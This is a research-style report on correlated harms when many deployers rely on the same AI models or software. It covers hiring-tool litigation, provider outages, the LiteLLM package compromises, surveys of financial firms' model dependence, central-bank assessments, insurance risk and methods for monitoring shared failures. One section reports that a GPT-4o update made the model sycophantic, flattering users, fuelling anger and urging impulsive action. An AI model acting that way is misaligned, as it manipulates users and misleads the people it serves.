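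Workday also argues that the plaintiffs got the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from employers with the features on and employers with them off. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Most applications end in rejection or silence wherever people send them, and the statements come from people who joined the case because employers had turned them down. A useful comparison would cover all applicants and measure whether the same people got fewer interviews from employers with the features on than from similar employers with them off.

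Workday may hold most of the records for such a comparison. The United States District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company stores its customers' applicant data and can see which customers have turned on AI features. With a customer's consent, it can look up the grade Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Its contracts normally prohibit it from examining applicants' personal data, except under a court order. With those records, an analyst could build a failure matrix with a row for each applicant and a column for each employer, and count how many people received low grades everywhere they applied.

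Testing for age discrimination would be harder. The court suggested that graduation dates or years of experience could stand in for age, but Workday says the data it has handed over contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. Repeated rejection of the same people could be measured without knowing their ages, but the lawsuit may never require that analysis. The law it relies on protects groups such as older workers, not people who receive low grades from many employers.

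The Workday case may also be linked to the earlier records. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's platform incorporated pymetrics through the Workday Assessment Connector. Workday's lawyers replied that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI features, but they offered no evidence for this at the time. If the lawyers are right, an applicant could be assessed by the same pymetrics model through Workday at one employer and through a different platform at another. Records from Workday alone would then show only part of the overlap.

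## Incidents in which many users were affected together

Outsiders usually need a research agreement or a lawsuit to see records like those of pymetrics and Workday. But outages, attacks and faulty updates often become public within hours, and the companies involved sometimes publish detailed accounts. These accounts are good evidence of how a failure spread and how long the repair took, but weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because companies choose which incidents to describe and seldom state how many customers lost service.

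### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI thinks a combination of changes caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One change used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, and such ratings can favour agreeable replies.

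OpenAI's usual automated evaluations looked good before release, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. A trial with more users would probably not have helped, because it would still have measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery.

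The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the withdrawal to users' complaints. According to OpenAI, staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, about three days after the rollout began, they changed its system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and was complete about five days after the rollout began.

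ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of OpenAI's first post on the episode. OpenAI did not report how many of them received flattering replies or were harmed.

The episode shows a gap in testing more than a failure across deployers. The fault was common enough for users to notice within days, and testing missed it because no test measured it, not because the tests were too small. OpenAI describes the fault only in ChatGPT, its own product. It would have been a failure across deployers if other companies' products had received the same update, for example through a model name that always points to the latest version.

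### Outages at model providers

An outage at a model provider is the simplest example of concentration risk. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, the programming agent Codex and OpenAI's API got errors between 7:44 a.m. and 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. OpenAI (2026) traces the outage to an infrastructure provider, which it doesn't name. During routine maintenance, the provider's system extended the work to network devices that should not have been included and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of one region.

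According to BTW Media, OpenAI opened a public notice at 8:36 a.m., 52 minutes after the time OpenAI later gave for the start of the incident. Its engineers began moving traffic away from the region at about 8:49. Service started to recover at 11:16, but then the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic began discarding traffic in other regions. OpenAI had to get the provider to lift those defences for critical systems, and service fully recovered six hours and 42 minutes after the first errors.

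The notice listed 12 components of the API as affected, so the outage could have reached any deployer whose product used them. OpenAI did not name or count the deployers that lost service, or give the share of requests that failed. A bank's chatbot, for example, may have stopped for the whole morning or recovered each time its software retried a request. Without those details, nobody can estimate from the notice how strongly deployers' failures were correlated that day.

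The report shows that the shared component can be the infrastructure beneath the model. A backup model from another developer would have helped a deployer only if that model did not depend on the same part of the infrastructure provider's network.

Two days later OpenAI's services failed again, for 51 minutes and then for another 34. This was the company's fourth disruption in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). This time the cause was internal. OpenAI's report on the outage (2026) explains that a configuration update did not match the version of a service already in use, so the service could not retrieve the user data needed for logging in and other functions. Engineers reversed the update, but a bug in the deployment system let an automatic process install it again.

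Outages at different providers can also coincide. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had problems on the morning of 3 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. This wording suggests one possible link, since AI companies rent computing power from one another. Another possible link is that people who can't reach one chatbot may turn to a second and overload it. As of 4 September, no public information confirmed a common cause. Whatever the cause, a deployer with one of these companies as its main supplier and another as its reserve could have lost both at once.

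### The LiteLLM library

LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program call more than 100 language models through one interface. A deployer that uses it to avoid depending on one model supplier may come to depend on LiteLLM instead. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the library to the Python package registry, PyPI. The models that deployers reached through the library did not cause the incident.

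The attackers got in through another shared tool. LiteLLM's company checked its code with Trivy, a security scanner, and its build system automatically installed the newest version of Trivy. Attackers had already tampered with the scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain that the altered scanner could read the passwords for publishing new releases because the build system gave every step access to them.

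The malicious versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, which they sent to the attackers. One version ran as soon as someone installed it, even if no program used LiteLLM. The other ran only when a program loaded the part of LiteLLM that relays requests to models.

Public accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted. The table compares LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and *LiteLLM Hack* by FutureSearch, a company that investigated the attack.

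| Account | Time from upload to quarantine | Downloads of the malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | no figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | over 119,000 |

The two download counts differ mostly because they cover periods of different lengths. The rates are similar, at about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute. FutureSearch counted only the downloads within its 46 minutes, so its count is too low if the packages stayed available longer. PyPI's figures probably deserve more weight, because it runs the registry and could see when it blocked the packages.

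The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of victims. A commenter in the Python forum thread *liteLLM compromised?* points out that some computers automatically copy everything on PyPI, sometimes repeatedly. A company's build system can also download the same package many times a day. Conversely, a company can download a package once and install it on hundreds of machines.

The security company CloudSEK later estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). CloudSEK cautions that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent checking. The number of pipelines is more than three times PyPI's download count. Stored copies could explain some of the difference, but the difference is still a reason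 to treat the estimate as rough.

One confirmed victim is Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" the attack had affected. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the attack on a library that deployers use also reached a supplier of the developers.

FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, according to its own report, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A mistake by the attackers made the malware easier to notice. It started a new copy of itself every time Python started, and each copy started Python again, so infected machines filled up with copies. Without this mistake, the malware might have collected passwords unnoticed for much longer. PyPI received 13 reports from users, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload,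 according to PyPI's timeline.

LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by 16:00 UTC, less than five and a half hours after the first upload. That protected new users, but each organisation that had installed one of the versions still had to replace every password and key on its infected machines, which no central update could do for it. Nobody has published figures on how long that took.

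A deployer's exposure depended on its installation settings as well as its use of LiteLLM. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on the library, of which 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. The other 12% were safe because their developers had specified an older version or ruled out newer ones. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were safe for the same reason. A count of LiteLLM's users would therefore have greatly overstated the number of victims.

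A similar attack happened seven months later. In May 2026, LiteLLM's staff had accidentally published a master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but never cancelled the key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) describes how an attacker used the key on 10 October to take control of the company's code repositories. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company relaxed that rule in the week of 19 October to publish fixes faster.

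The attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00, and by 13:23 it was no longer available on PyPI. The Docker images, which had been safe in March, were also malicious this time, and removing them took until 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models they gave access to. To be sure of replacing its credentials before the attacker tried them, a deployer had to learn of the attack and act within an afternoon.

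Both attacks are examples of adoption-driven harm and concentration risk. PyPI notes that most malware on the registry arrives in new packages that attackers hope someone will install, whereas these attackers put theirs into software already in wide use. According to PyPI, LiteLLM was normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

### Seven outages in one week

Failures can also coincide without a shared cause. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, seven large organisations had technical failures that made the news. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) collected the explanations in an Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

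| Date | Organisation | What stopped or slowed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | A server upgrade that failed and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | All US departures, for more than four hours | A network malfunction |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions | A software bug |
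| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | An outage in its own system |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Maintenance; security patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

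The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also said that AI had not caused its outage. Many people on social media suspected a connection anyway.

Whether seven failures in a week is suspicious depends on how many there usually are. If newsworthy outages at large organisations happen independently and average two a week, a week with seven or more will occur by chance about once in four years. If the average is four, it will occur about once every nine weeks. The companies' statements describe only individual outages, so they don't help establish the usual rate. News coverage can also distort the apparent rate. After a global Microsoft outage and the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, reporters were probably more willing to write about trouble signing in to a hotel app.

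The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI tools had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the authorities urged all its users to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

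Patching could make failures coincide even at organisations that share no AI model. If an AI tool finds a flaw in widely used software, thousands of organisations may install the repair in the same few weeks, and a small share of those installations will go wrong. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP repairs caused some limited outages and delays. But of the seven outages, only the NSA's has an official explanation that involves those repairs. The PHP alert cannot have prompted the network fix that Microsoft partly blamed, because Microsoft began installing that fix in the summer. A proper test of this idea would require maintenance records from many organisations, including those where nothing failed.

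### The same wrong decision by many deployers

The outages stopped products from working, the LiteLLM attacks stole secrets, and OpenAI described the flattery only in its own product. None of these incidents shows many independent deployers making the same wrong decision at once, such as hospitals recording the same wrong dose or lenders refusing the same creditworthy borrower. A handful of well-documented cases can't rule out such shared errors, which may be rare or may go unrecorded.

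Incidents that affect many users together could be rare, because deployers use different prompts, documents and filters, and in some products a person checks the model's answer before anyone acts on it. Benchmark studies also disagree about how much of the overlap between models' mistakes comes from the models and how much from hard questions.

Incidents seem more likely to go unrecorded the more ordinary each error looks on its own. During an outage, every deployer knows that its product has stopped, and malware leaves files that others can search for, but a wrong decision usually looks like any other mistake in the deployer's files. Suppose 200 hospitals use note-taking software that runs on one model, and each finds about 50 errors a month. If a faulty update added two more at each hospital, nobody would notice, because chance alone typically moves a hospital's count by about seven. Across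 all the hospitals, the total would rise from 10,000 to 10,400, while chance typically moves it by only about 100. The fault would be obvious in the combined figures, but normally nobody combines them.

Timing also makes such events harder to record. Incident reports describe something that began and ended on particular dates, but different employers may wrongly reject the same person in the same way over several years. No employer could have reported the repeated rejections in the pymetrics data as an incident, because none could see them.

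Someone who noticed a shared error would still have to trace it to the model and make it public, which companies have little reason to do unless the law requires it. If shared wrong decisions happened once a month and each had a 1% chance of becoming public, the chance that none would become public in five years would be 55% (0.99⁶⁰). If each had a 50% chance, that figure would be almost zero. How much can be concluded from an empty record therefore depends on the chance of publication, which nobody has measured for this kind of event.

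A sudden, serious error is probably much more likely to be reported than a subtle one. If an update made hundreds of banks' chatbots give customers the same wrong account balance on one morning, customers would complain at once and journalists would soon compare the banks. A lack of such reports would therefore be fair evidence that errors of this kind are rare, but almost no evidence about whether models have a slight tendency to reject the same qualified applicants or miss the same symptom.

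The way AI incident databases describe events can add to the difficulty. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that covers the March attack in the entry *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary concentrates on Mercor and mentions the thousands of other firms only in passing. Someone using the entry to count incidents and named victims would find one incident and one company.

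Victims may stay silent even when an incident is widely known. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin's article on the second LiteLLM attack appeared on 26 October, five days after about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version.

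## Surveys and official assessments of dependence on a few suppliers

Incident reports seldom include the number of deployers a failure could have reached. Any estimate of joint harm depends on whose models organisations use, and surveys can help by collecting this information. In the earlier example of three employers, raising one model's share of employers from 10% to 50% made rejection by all three more than twelve times as common.

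### Which models financial firms use

Some of the most detailed figures come from finance. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. These were 203 fintechs (technology companies that offer financial services), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors, and 130 central banks and other authorities. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to Global News.

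Among the fintechs and traditional institutions, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. The top three cloud companies served more than 80% of these firms. Most of the organisations built on other companies' models instead of training their own from scratch.

The four percentages for models add up to 183% because many firms use several suppliers, so the percentages aren't market shares. At least a third of firms must use both OpenAI and Google. The figures also don't distinguish between a bank whose staff use a model to summarise documents and one that uses a model to help decide who gets a loan.

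What firms use a supplier's models for matters more for some harms than for others. An outage at OpenAI could disrupt any firm that uses its models, whatever the task. But a shared model can lead lenders to wrongly refuse the same borrower only if they all use it for lending decisions. If all of the 76% of firms that use OpenAI's models used them for lending decisions, three lenders chosen at random would all do so 44% of the time (0.76³). If only one lender in ten did, the figure would be 0.1%. The survey found that 54% of firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, but much of that may be older machine learning, and the figure doesn't show whose models they use.

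The margin of error on the 76% would be about five percentage points if the 352 financial firms were a random sample, but they probably weren't. Staff at regulators, banks and industry bodies helped distribute the survey, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. The percentages also give a small fintech the same weight as a global bank. The survey provides little evidence about dependence within most countries, because it covered only about four organisations per jurisdiction on average.

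Figures for businesses in general often measure adoption without identifying the supplier. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that about 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI. Neither figure shows how many developers those organisations rely on.

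### Dependence that a survey misses

A firm can report only the suppliers it knows about. Global News reports that 69% of all 628 respondents used OpenAI. Combined with the shares for financial firms (76%) and regulators (48%), this implies that roughly 70% of the AI vendors did too. Some vendors may use its models only for office work. If half of those using OpenAI, or 35% of all vendors, build its models into their products, a bank that does not buy from OpenAI directly but buys products from three randomly chosen vendors would still have a 73% chance of depending on it (1 − 0.65³).

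The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which about half of the respondents had only a "partial understanding" of the AI technologies they used. Such firms may be unable to name the model inside a product they bought, much less the cloud company or software library it relies on.

Two firms that name the same supplier may also have less in common than they appear to. One may use an old, fine-tuned version of a model and the other the latest version with a different prompt. A more useful survey would ask which model and version a firm uses, for which decisions, through which vendors, and how long the firm could manage without that model.

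### The European Central Bank's assessment

The European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026) on 18 November. The study draws on recent surveys, evidence from banks and investment funds, and new research, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). It warns that relying on a few model and cloud providers can expose financial institutions to the same risks even if they use AI for different tasks. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" adds to operational risk for companies and public authorities.

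The study also introduces an indicator of companies' exposure to AI, and found that a sizeable share were exposed to opportunities and risks from AI, mostly in information technology and finance. Exposure is broader than dependence on a supplier. A publisher that uses no AI may be exposed because chatbots are taking its readers, and a bank that lends to the publisher is then exposed as well. Two companies can also be equally exposed while using different models. The indicator can help a supervisor decide which industries to examine first, but it doesn't measure the market share needed to calculate joint failures.

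According to EconoTimes, the study also reports that users handed over a task instead of working on it with the model in 39% of task-oriented interactions on Anthropic's Claude.ai in August 2025, up from 27% in January. If the same is happening in banks, fewer people may be checking a model's answers before anyone acts on them, and shared errors could be missed. However, the figure covers one company's chat service, not banks in particular.

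The study recommends that authorities collect better data on how firms use AI, supervise critical providers more closely and adapt market safeguards. Better data is needed because the study's own sources differ too much in their definitions, questions and respondents for their results to be directly comparable.

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) ranked the features of AI that could worsen a financial crisis. They wrote for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They put the difficulty of monitoring AI first, followed by concentration among a few providers and the widespread use of similar models. The ranking is an expert judgement about what deserves attention and doesn't estimate how likely any of these problems is to cause a crisis.

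Cecchetti and colleagues also note that the main developers of AI are outside the remit of financial supervisors. They used Google's NotebookLM to draft their executive summary, then edited it extensively.

### From similar models to simultaneous selling

The Bank of England's April 2025 report explains how similar models could deepen a market fall. Investment firms may rely on the same few models or datasets, or develop very similar models of their own. Their models then favour the same assets, so the firms tend to gain and lose money at the same time. If many of them have borrowed to invest, a fall in prices can force them all to sell at once, which pushes prices down further.

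For example, suppose a fund owns £100 million of bonds, bought with £10 million of its own money and £90 million of loans. Its lenders limit its holdings to ten times its own money. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, the fund has £99 million of bonds and £9 million of its own money. It can then keep only £90 million of bonds, so the £1 million loss forces it to sell £9 million.

If ten such funds own the same bonds, they must sell £90 million in total. Suppose a sale of that size lowers the price by another 0.5%, and smaller sales lower it proportionally less. Each further fall in price forces more sales. The table compares this case with one in which only two of the ten funds own the bonds.

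| Fall in the bonds' price | Two funds own them | Ten funds own them |
|---|---|---|
| The original shock | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| After the first forced sales | 0.10% | 0.50% |
| After the second forced sales | 0.01% | 0.23% |
| After all later sales | almost zero | 0.16% |
| Total | 1.11% | 1.89% |

Five times as many owners cause about eight times as much additional damage, because when one fund sells, the others have to sell more. A risk manager who considers one fund alone would see only its own £9 million sale. The Bank of England also warns that individual firms may not take account of their combined effect on the market. If this kind of selling happened in a major bond market, companies and households could find it harder or more expensive to borrow.

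For similar models to start this process, the funds must also own the same assets, have borrowed heavily, and trade in a market where their sales move the price. The process can also start without AI, since hedge funds that borrow heavily now play a much larger role in government bond markets. According to The Next Web (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which coordinates the world's central banks, warns that this creates "risks of fire sales and de-leveraging feedback loops". After a crash, investigators would therefore have to show that the funds bought the same bonds because of their models and not simply because the bonds looked cheap.

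AI might also make markets safer. The Bank of England says it could improve risk management, leaving fewer borrowers unprepared for a fall in prices. The Bank also says AI could help investment managers offer clients more varied portfolios, which would make their positions less correlated. In April 2025 the Bank saw no sign that fully autonomous AI trading models were widely used. In the simulations of investors leaving a fund, runs occurred among algorithms that learned by trial and error but not among copies of a language model.

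A shared weakness could spread through the financial system by way of lending as well as selling. The Bank of England describes banks that misjudge the same borrowers because their models share a flaw. The loans might look sound for years, until many banks discover their losses at the same time and cut back on lending. The Bank compares this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis.

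In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it was using scenarios and simulations to study risks such as herding, in which traders all make the same move. The Bank was responding to the committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Cecchetti and colleagues suggest ways to interrupt forced selling, including stronger circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices fall sharply, and changes to the terms on which central banks lend in a crisis. In the example with ten funds, a pause would give other buyers time to arrive, and a temporary loan could let the funds keep their bonds. Neither measure would require knowing which models the funds used.

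### When the supplier runs out of money

The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June, lists the sustainability of AI-related investments among the main pressure points in the world economy. The BIS compares the boom, which Fortune (2026) puts at $1 trillion, with earlier ones that ended when investment reversed, such as the British railway bubble of the 1840s. In its press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline*, the BIS adds that companies are increasingly borrowing to finance AI and that the links between companies in the AI supply chain are complex.

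This matters for concentration risk because a deployer can lose a model without any technical fault. A developer that ran short of money could raise its prices, withdraw its less profitable models or close, and safety tests on its models do not assess its finances. Outages usually last hours, but a deployer whose supplier closed would have to switch to another model permanently, perhaps at the same time as thousands of others.

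### Claims that arrive together

Insurers have a direct financial interest in how often their customers fail together. In November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a study of this risk. It warns that AI systems that seem independent often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026). Buying from several suppliers therefore doesn't automatically protect a company. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) adds that failures could spread across whole industries. The study offers expert judgement on how this could happen but does not measure losses.

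An example shows why insurers find such losses hard to cover. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of making a £1 million claim. It can expect ten claims a year, so it charges each customer £10,000, plus its costs and profit. If the claims are independent, the insurer will receive more than 20 in a year less than once every 600 years, so modest reserves are enough.

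Now suppose that claims arise only from a fault in a model that all the customers use, and that this fault occurs once in 100 years on average. The expected cost per customer is the same. But if the fault occurs in the fifth year, the insurer has collected £50 million and owes £1 billion.

Insurers usually protect themselves by covering customers in different places and industries, since a flood in Italy doesn't damage factories in Canada. This may not protect them from flaws in a popular base model. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns in a report that such flaws could cause losses across industries and countries at the same time, according to Bolivar in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

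Past claims are also a poor guide to this risk. An insurer facing the one-in-100-year fault would have a 90% chance of no claims in its first ten years, and might conclude that its prices were too high. In another industry report, Lockton Re and Armilla similarly call loss histories unreliable for systemic AI risk, according to Asia Insurance Review.

After a loss, insurers may struggle to establish who caused it. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* states that insurance needs risks that people can understand and attribute. A wrong answer from a bank's chatbot might come from the developer's model, a vendor's filter or the bank's own documents, and the developer, vendor and bank may each have a different insurer.

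According to The Royal Gazette, Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to set aggregation limits, which cap the total an insurer pays for connected losses. A limit of £100 million would save the insurer in the example, but each customer would receive only £100,000 of a £1 million loss. Customers would still have good cover for individual failures, but very little for a failure they all shared.

### How much weight expert judgement deserves

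Central banks and insurers can see contracts, confidential records and near misses that outside researchers cannot. They can also reason about events that have not happened yet and so appear in no incident database. For instance, shared models could lead to forced selling because of how lending to investment funds works, and it would be unwise to ignore this risk until a crash provided data. But this kind of judgement is much better for identifying how a harm could happen than for estimating how often it will.

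Experts' interests may influence what they emphasise. Insurers can sell new policies to companies that worry about AI, and Gallagher Re presents the lack of suitable cover as a business opportunity. Insurers also lose money if they underestimate the risk, which gives them a strong reason to take it seriously and perhaps to exaggerate it when setting prices. Zurich discloses a further link to its academic partner, as it sponsors five doctoral researchers through a laboratory with the University of St. Gallen and ETH Zurich. The laboratory guarantees both universities academic freedom, according to Insurtech Insights' *Zurich Launches AI Lab*.

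In the Cambridge survey, 43% of regulators were concerned about concentration, compared with 28% of financial firms. On dependence on critical third parties, 43% of regulators were concerned, compared with only 23% of AI vendors. These gaps may reflect interests. Official bodies have reasons to emphasise danger, because people blame them for crises they failed to foresee, while companies that sell or use AI have reasons to play it down. But regulators also see many firms at once, whereas a single firm sees mainly its own contracts.

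The official warnings are also less independent than one might assume from their number. The ECB had already warned of herding in *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), and its president, Christine Lagarde, also chairs the ESRB. Cecchetti and colleagues build on earlier reports from several international institutions, including the BIS, and the Bank of England cites some of the same institutions. If the early reports overestimated a danger, the later ones may have repeated the mistake.

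## Monitoring methods that could detect shared failures

Surveys can estimate how many deployers rely on a model, but they can't show whether it is harming people at several of them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that signs of an incident may be scattered among a developer's partners, cloud companies and the businesses that build on its model. The signs to look for depend on the harm. The timings in the table are rough estimates.

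| Harm | Signal | Who holds the data | Earliest it could appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint outage | Many products return errors in the same few minutes | Developers, cloud companies, deployers; anyone who tests public products | Minutes |
| Shared error | Products on one model start failing the same test cases, or one model attracts unusually many reports of one fault | Deployers, testers, bodies that collect complaints | A day for a sudden fault, years for a slight one |
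| Shared attack | The same unusual prompt or malicious file turns up at many accounts or deployers | Developers of hosted models, package registries, security companies | Hours after attackers start to reuse it |
| Same people rejected | More people meet rejection everywhere than independent decisions would produce | Employers, lenders and their software vendors | Weeks or months, once enough people have applied to several deployers |
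| Converging output | Work by different people becomes more alike than it was before the model's release | Developers, publishers, online platforms | Months, once a large share of people use the model |

Four methods could pick up such signals.

### Linking outcomes across deployers

Suppose two lenders want to know whether they turn away the same people. Both use the same procedure to replace applicants' names with codes, so a person who applied to both has the same code at each. A trusted third party matches the codes, keeps only the people who applied to both, and marks each lender's rejections in a table like a failure matrix.

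If each lender rejects 40% of these people, independent decisions would lead both to reject 16% of them (0.4 × 0.4). If both in fact reject 30%, the correlation between their decisions is

(0.30 − 0.16) / (0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.58

The numerator is the excess over the independence baseline. The denominator is the largest excess possible, which would occur if the lenders rejected exactly the same 40%.

An excess this large would show up in a small sample. Among 100 people who applied to both lenders, chance alone would produce 30 or more joint rejections only about once in 3,000 times. Detecting an excess of two percentage points would require data on well over 1,000 people.

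The correlation doesn't show what caused it, however. Suppose 28% of applicants can't afford the loan, and both lenders correctly reject all of them. If each lender also independently rejects one in six of the others by mistake, it rejects 40% of applicants in total, and both lenders reject 30%. The correlation is again 0.58, although the lenders' mistakes are unrelated.

A comparison group would help separate the shared model's effect from other causes of joint rejection. If similar pairs of lenders that use unrelated models jointly reject 28% of their shared applicants, the shared model probably accounts for only about two of the 30 percentage points. But the comparison group shrinks as more lenders adopt the model. Once every lender uses it, it may be impossible to tell hard cases from shared errors, as Jo and colleagues found with benchmarks. A regulator would do better to start collecting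 records while many lenders still use other models.

The pymetrics study linked people's records across employers, but US government data don't allow this. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission collects yearly workforce figures from every company with at least 100 employees, but only as anonymous totals, so nobody can follow a person from one employer to the next. Where privacy rules out linkage, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* suggests using the Current Population Survey to track how long people search for work. Longer searches could be a reason to investigate, although a recession would also lengthen them.

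The study also warns against using a vendor's market share as a substitute for linked records, because market share doesn't show how often the vendor's models reject the same people. Even linked records cover only people who apply more than once, so someone who gives up after one rejection never appears as a systemic failure.

### Counting incident reports by model

Drug regulators receive reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients, often without knowing how many people took the drug. The proportional reporting ratio works around this by comparing a side effect's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs. Alternatives include the likelihood-ratio tests and Bayesian methods cited in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026).

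To apply the ratio to AI, an analyst would collect reports about many products, find out which base model each product uses, and sort the reports by type of fault. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 reports on one model describe invented drug doses, compared with 50 of the 10,000 reports on all other models. The shares are 3% and 0.5%, so the reporting ratio is 6. Someone would then read the 30 reports to check whether they describe the same fault and come from different deployers.

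The ratio depends on what else people report, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that the model's users are six times as likely to encounter the fault. If a famous outage prompted another 5,000 reports on the same model, invented doses would make up 30 of 6,000 reports, or 0.5%. The ratio would fall to 1, even though the model invented doses as often as before.

Many people who complain about a product won't know which model it uses. Suppose the analyst can identify this model in only one in ten of the reports that concern it, and counts the rest with the other models. The comparison becomes 3 of 100 reports against 77 of 10,900. The ratio is still about 4.2, but it now depends on three reports, which could easily be a coincidence.

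Reporting ratios compare the share of one product's reports that describe a given harm with the share for other products, so they are poor at detecting shared failures. If every developer's model invents drug doses equally often, the ratio for each is about 1, however many patients receive the wrong dose. People also can't report a harm they don't notice. A job applicant rejected by ten employers has no way of knowing that one model scored all ten applications.

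The history of drug monitoring shows that some types of harm are easier to detect than others. In August 2001 Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, after reports linked it to deaths from a severe breakdown of muscle. The cases stood out because the condition is rare, but the withdrawal still came four years after US approval. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, was on the market for five years before Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a clinical trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Similarly, individual reports might reveal an AI model that occasionally produced an absurd dose, but detecting a slight increase in ordinary errors in medical notes would probably require a controlled comparison.

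In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well public incident reports track a harm that companies must also report to the authorities. They compared 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on press coverage, with collision reports from California. Those reports are an unusually complete record because the state requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days.

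From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly numbers in the two records had a correlation of only 0.12. The database contained no incidents for 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. On average, 170 days passed between an incident and its report in the database. Shifting one record by up to six months raised the correlation only to 0.20, which could be chance, so delay doesn't explain the mismatch.

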